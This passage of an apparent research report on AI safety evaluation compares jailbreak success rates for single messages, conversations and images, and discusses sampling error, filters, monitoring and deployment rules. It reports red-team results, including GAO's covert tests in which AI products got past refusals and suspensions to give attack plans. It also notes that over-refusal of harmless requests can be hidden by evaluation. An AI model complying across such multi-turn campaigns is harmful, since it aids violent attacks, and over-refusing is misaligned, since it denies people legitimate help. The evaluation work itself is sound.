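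Training on single messages helped much less than training on conversations. Hu and colleagues counted a conversation as passing only if its average safety score was close to the maximum. The untrained 3B model passed 12.55 percent of the time. Training on single-turn examples raised the pass rate to 21.77 percent, and training on conversations raised it to 41.61 percent. Adding the second stage lowered the single-turn version's rate to 17.14 percent but raised the conversation version's to about 55.5 percent. This is some of the best evidence that refusal training on single messages carries over poorly to conversations, at least for small models. The results don't show whether the images mattered, because both kinds of training included them.

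It's also unclear how much the training increased over-refusal. Helpfulness scores went up, but the judge is told not to mark a correct refusal as unhelpful, and most of the test conversations come from safety benchmarks, so a model could score well while refusing more harmless requests. The pass rate of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose less, by 14 points.

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports a second method of this kind, which improved LLaVA-NeXT-7B's safety on SafeMT by 19 percent and its helpfulness by 32 percent. On its own, rewarding good replies brought only modest gains, because the model often answered even when it recognised a harmful intention, so the researchers also taught it how to refuse.

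Developers can also train a separate filter on conversations. Huang and colleagues' filter caught 88 percent of the dialogues with unsafe model replies in their test set, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5-mini and 17 percent for Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety filter. Their filter had the advantage of training on dialogues from the same source as the test set, so it would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe dialogues from other sources.

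## From rates by format to a claim about real use

A model can fail more often in conversations than on single messages and still have a single-turn score that roughly matches its failure rate in real use. Whether the two match depends on how harmful requests reach the model and how closely the test resembles the product people use.

### How often people hold conversations and send images

Recent estimates of the share of conversations with several turns range from under 40 to over 75 percent, probably because they cover different kinds of use. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examines two batches of commercial conversations that users had agreed to share. In the first, 302 of 809 usable conversations (37 percent) were multi-turn and in English, and in the second, 368 of 940 (39 percent). Both figures are minimums because they leave out multi-turn conversations in other languages. The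 high figure is for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that 75.9 percent of agent sessions had at least two user messages, and the median was ten.

Older chat data fall nearer the low end. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that over 60 percent of conversations in WildChat and 67 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections, consist of one message and one reply. In their own data, the median conversation had about four user messages. But they recruited people to chat for up to ten minutes per task, which may have made the conversations longer than usual.

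The share of conversations that have multiple turns understates the share of messages that follow earlier ones, because longer conversations contain more messages. In Jin and colleagues' data, 25.2 percent of user messages opened a conversation. For the agent sessions, the averages in *PersonaForge* imply about 5 percent. So even if most conversations were single-turn, most messages could still follow earlier ones, and a single-turn test doesn't cover those messages.

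Data on image use are more limited. In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) analysed 42,617 Microsoft Copilot sessions and 23,413 ChatGPT sessions from 2024 and early 2025 in which the user uploaded an image. They describe what people do with images, but say that researchers still don't know how often people attach them. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia rose from 2 percent of ChatGPT messages to just over 7 percent within a year. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the underlying study, which covers 1.5 million conversations. The multimedia figure includes requests to create images, so it isn't the share of messages with an image attached.

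In an audit of 200 image sessions, Ye and colleagues found that only 30 percent of the tasks needed the image. People often send a screenshot of code or a table to save typing it out as text. Pictures of words are therefore an important format to test, especially since Shi and colleagues found that attacks with such pictures succeeded more often than attacks with pictures of scenes.

These figures all describe ordinary use, most of it presumably harmless. The weighted average requires each format's share of harmful requests, but usage studies like these sort conversations by length or task, not by harm. The shares for harmful requests could easily differ from those for ordinary use. Someone planning a complicated crime probably needs many messages, while someone who wants an offensive joke may send one and give up after a refusal.

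ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings. Cases like these are strong evidence that serious misuse happens, but they don't show how common it is or which formats it usually involves.

### Why test rates can't be multiplied by usage shares

Suppose 40 percent of harmful requests to GPT-5.4 came in conversations and the rest as single messages. With Cisco's rates of 24.68 percent for conversations and 2.74 percent for single messages, the formula gives an overall violation rate of 11.5 percent. This wouldn't be a good estimate of real use even if the 40 percent were right, because Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Cisco warns against treating its results for particular subjects or techniques as estimates of real-world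 prevalence.

Suppose a model complies with 50 of 1,000 different harmful requests, a rate of 5 percent. A tester builds a set of 100 of these requests and includes 40 of the 50 that work, because they also worked on other models. The measured rate is now 40 percent. If the tester selects this strongly for conversations but not for single messages, the test will show a large gap between the two formats, one that real users would never encounter.

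An overall success rate also depends on how many requests it includes on each subject. Across Cisco's 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.33 percent of the time for requests about murder and 3.70 percent for bomb threats, so changing the mix could move the overall rate almost anywhere between these figures. Cisco ran about five attacks per model on most subjects, so a kind of request that is common in real use counts about as much as a rare one.

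Testers could correct for this if they knew how often each kind of harmful request occurs in real use. They could also replay a random sample of real harmful requests. Either method would give a violation rate for real use, but not the number of incidents, because many people who get a forbidden reply never act on it, and some who do will fail.

### When a rare format still matters

A format can be rare and still account for most of the harm. Suppose 99 percent of harmful requests are single messages, with a violation rate of 2 percent, and the other 1 percent come in conversations, with a violation rate of 20 percent. Conversations account for about a tenth of the violations. But if a violation in a conversation does 50 times as much harm as one in a single message, perhaps because the model helps with a whole plan instead of answering one question, conversations cause about five times as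 much total harm as single messages.

Usage shares can also change once people learn which format gets harmful requests answered. The invented model in the first section had an overall violation rate of 2.26 percent when conversations and images each made up 1 percent of harmful requests. If a tenth of the people sending single messages switched to conversations, the rate would rise to 4.02 percent without any change in the model. Today's shares are a poor predictor of future risk from attackers who are willing to switch.

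Ordinary users may not switch much. In Jin and colleagues' data, users retried or revised an earlier request in only 2.9 percent of their messages. But these were everyday tasks that a model would seldom refuse, so people might retry much more often after a refusal.

### Bare models and finished products

Most of the rates so far were measured on a bare model. A finished product may also have a system prompt, and adding one greatly improved how Anthropic's models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. The product may also have filters that check messages and replies, and monitoring that can lead to a suspended account.

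A filter can reduce the difference between formats in percentage points while increasing the ratio between them. If a filter on GPT-5.4 caught 90 percent of violations in single messages but only half of those in conversations (both figures are invented), the single-message rate would fall from 2.74 to about 0.3 percent and the conversation rate from 24.68 to about 12.3 percent. The difference would shrink from 22 percentage points to 12, but the conversation rate would go from 9 times the single-message rate to 45 times.

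Account monitoring works differently, because it limits how often someone can try. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try leads to a suspension with probability q. If the tries are independent, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 2 percent and q at 10 percent, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 17 percent. Without suspensions, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. A test with one try per request doesn't measure this benefit of monitoring, so it can make a product look less safe than it is. But monitoring does little if attackers can easily open new accounts, or if the suspension comes after the forbidden reply.

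### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested finished products. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes GAO's tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms that April according to usage statistics. GAO released the results on November 18.

GAO chose two scenarios after talking with experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two products to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers can't tell which product gave which result.

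In less than 12 hours, each of the four products gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Each also had safeguards that activated, such as refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, but investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable.

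This is good evidence that the protections around all four products could fail against people prepared to spend several hours. GAO didn't publish how it got past the safeguards, so the results don't show that the conversations caused the failures. Some of its techniques might have worked in a single message.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports a different objection from the companies, that the tests had no control group to show whether investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how much danger the products add. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the products assembled it into plans within hours, work that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. A control group with the same investigators, the same deadline and only a search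 engine would have tested that claim, but it isn't needed to show that the safeguards failed.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also noted that GAO used a paid US account. The company applies different moderation rules to such accounts because it considers them lower risk, so free accounts might have given different results. Raw Story reports that one company locked GAO's account only after its product had provided the information. An evaluation that counted the suspension as a successful defence would have missed that failure. ABC News reports that all four companies say they have improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

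#### Why four tests give no rate

Investigators tested each product once, so each success rules out very little. Even if a team like GAO's would succeed with a product only 5 percent of the time, it could succeed on the first try. Treating the four successes as repeats of one test would give a lower limit of 47 percent on the success rate at 95 percent confidence, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. But the tests covered four products and two scenarios, and GAO chose the scenarios for their seriousness, so the 47 percent wouldn't apply to any single product or to harmful requests in general.

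"Four out of four" also can't be compared with a benchmark's attack success rate. Each of GAO's tests was a campaign of up to 12 hours, and at least some of the prompts triggered a safeguard. The success rate per message for the same tests would have been below 100 percent, perhaps far below.

### How many tests a rate needs

Larger tests do give usable rates. If a model fails in a share p of n independent tests, the usual approximate margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

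1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In Cisco's tests, 11.16 percent of about 466 multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The formula gives a margin of 2.9 points, so the true rate on this kind of attack is probably between about 8 and 14 percent.

The attacks may not be independent, though. Cisco ran about 4.8 attacks in each conversation, and if those attacks share a goal, one success makes the others more likely. In the extreme case, where all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, the 466 attacks carry only as much information as 97 independent ones, and the margin is 6.3 points. The real margin is probably between that and the margin for fully independent attacks.

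The formula breaks down for very small tests. Most of Cisco's results for one model on one subject rest on five attacks. If none of the five succeeds, p is zero and the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved the model perfectly safe. A better method asks how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

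A model that fails 45 percent of the time would still pass all five tests about once in 20 attempts. Passing all five is therefore almost no evidence that a model is safe on a subject. One failure in five isn't informative either, since the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent. Cisco warns that results from cells this small can suggest what to test next but shouldn't be used as estimates for individual models.

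When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that a violation rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it's below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Running that many tests is easy enough with single messages, but slow and expensive with conversations that need a live attacker or an expert reviewer. This may be one reason published multi-turn rates so often have wide margins of error.

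Running more tests makes a rate more precise without making the requests more realistic. A million attacks from an unusually hard set would give a very precise rate for that set, but that rate could still differ from the one in real use.

### What a fuller score would report

A more useful score would give a separate rate for each format, with enough detail to interpret it. Here is an invented example:

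| Interaction format | Search budget | Tests | Violation rate (95% interval) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single text message | 1 try | 2,000 | 2.5% (1.9–3.3%) | 3% |
| Text conversation | 10 turns, no restarts | 500 | 14% (11.2–17.3%) | 4% |
| One message with an image | 1 try | 500 | 4% (2.6–6.1%) | 9% |
| Conversation with images | 10 turns, no restarts | 200 | 18% (13.3–23.9%) | 8% |

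A buyer could see from this, but not from a single average, that the model is weakest in conversations with images and that images make it refuse more harmless requests. But the intervals for the two kinds of conversation overlap, so it isn't certain which is worse. When several formats have similar rates, the highest measured rate also tends to be a slight overestimate, because chance partly determines which format ranks highest.

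The search budgets differ, so the table alone doesn't show that conversation itself weakens the model. To check that, a tester would add a row for single messages with ten tries each. The table is enough for someone who only wants to know how a chat product might fail, provided the budgets match what users can do.

The score should also be published with the judge's name and its error rates in each format, since a judge that is harsher on conversations can create a gap between formats. The configuration should be included too, meaning the model version, whether reasoning was on, the system prompt and any filters. Turning on reasoning halved Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate, so a score for "Grok" without this detail could be badly wrong for a particular customer. For this reason, Cisco wants developers to disclose how such settings affect safety.

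Cisco also asks developers to publish success rates for each attack strategy with every release. This seems worthwhile because success rates for the same strategy differed so much between models. It also proposes holding a release for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most effective attack templates or any of the three weakest content types. Cisco chose 3 points because the largest margin of error on any model's single-turn rate was 2.11 points.

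But that margin applies to a rate based on all 2,006 prompts, and each template covers only some of them. If a template had 100 prompts and worked 30 percent of the time, the margin on the difference between two independent tests would be about 13 points. Using the same prompts in both tests would reduce the margin, but a 3-point rule could still delay many releases because of noise.

### Cisco's 15-point rule

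Cisco's third proposal is a manual review before deployment for any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. The rule flags eight of the 15 models in Cisco's study. Five of them did worse in conversations, and the other three, all Nova models, did worse on single messages.

The rule is simple and sensibly includes gaps in both directions. A company that looked only at conversations would miss how weak Nova 2 Lite is on single messages.

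The main problem is that the gap between the two rates doesn't show how safe a model is. A model that failed 60 percent of the time in both formats would pass. A model that failed 0 percent of the time in single-turn tests and 14 percent in the other format would also pass, although its single-turn score would be very misleading. No model with both rates below 15 percent can trigger the rule, however many times higher one rate is than the other.

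Whether a model falls under the 15-point threshold also depends on the test. The *MT-JailBench* results suggest that a developer could probably get under it by using a stricter judge or a smaller search budget, without making the model any safer. The rule would need a standard test to mean the same thing for every model.

Sampling error also matters near the 15-point threshold for review. GPT-5.2's measured gap is 18.76 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points even if the attacks are independent, so its true gap could be just below 15. Claude Opus 4.6 is not flagged for review because its measured gap is 13 or 14 points, but its true gap could be above 15.

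A limit on the violation rate in each format would be a better basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. A company could set lower limits for formats that its customers use heavily or in which failures would be severe, and require the upper end of the 95 percent interval to fall below the limit for each format. This rule would exclude the model that fails 60 percent of the time in both formats, and a developer couldn't pass by running only five tests. A large gap would still be a good reason to investigate, since it may be caused by a filter that reads only the latest message or by safety training that covered only one format.
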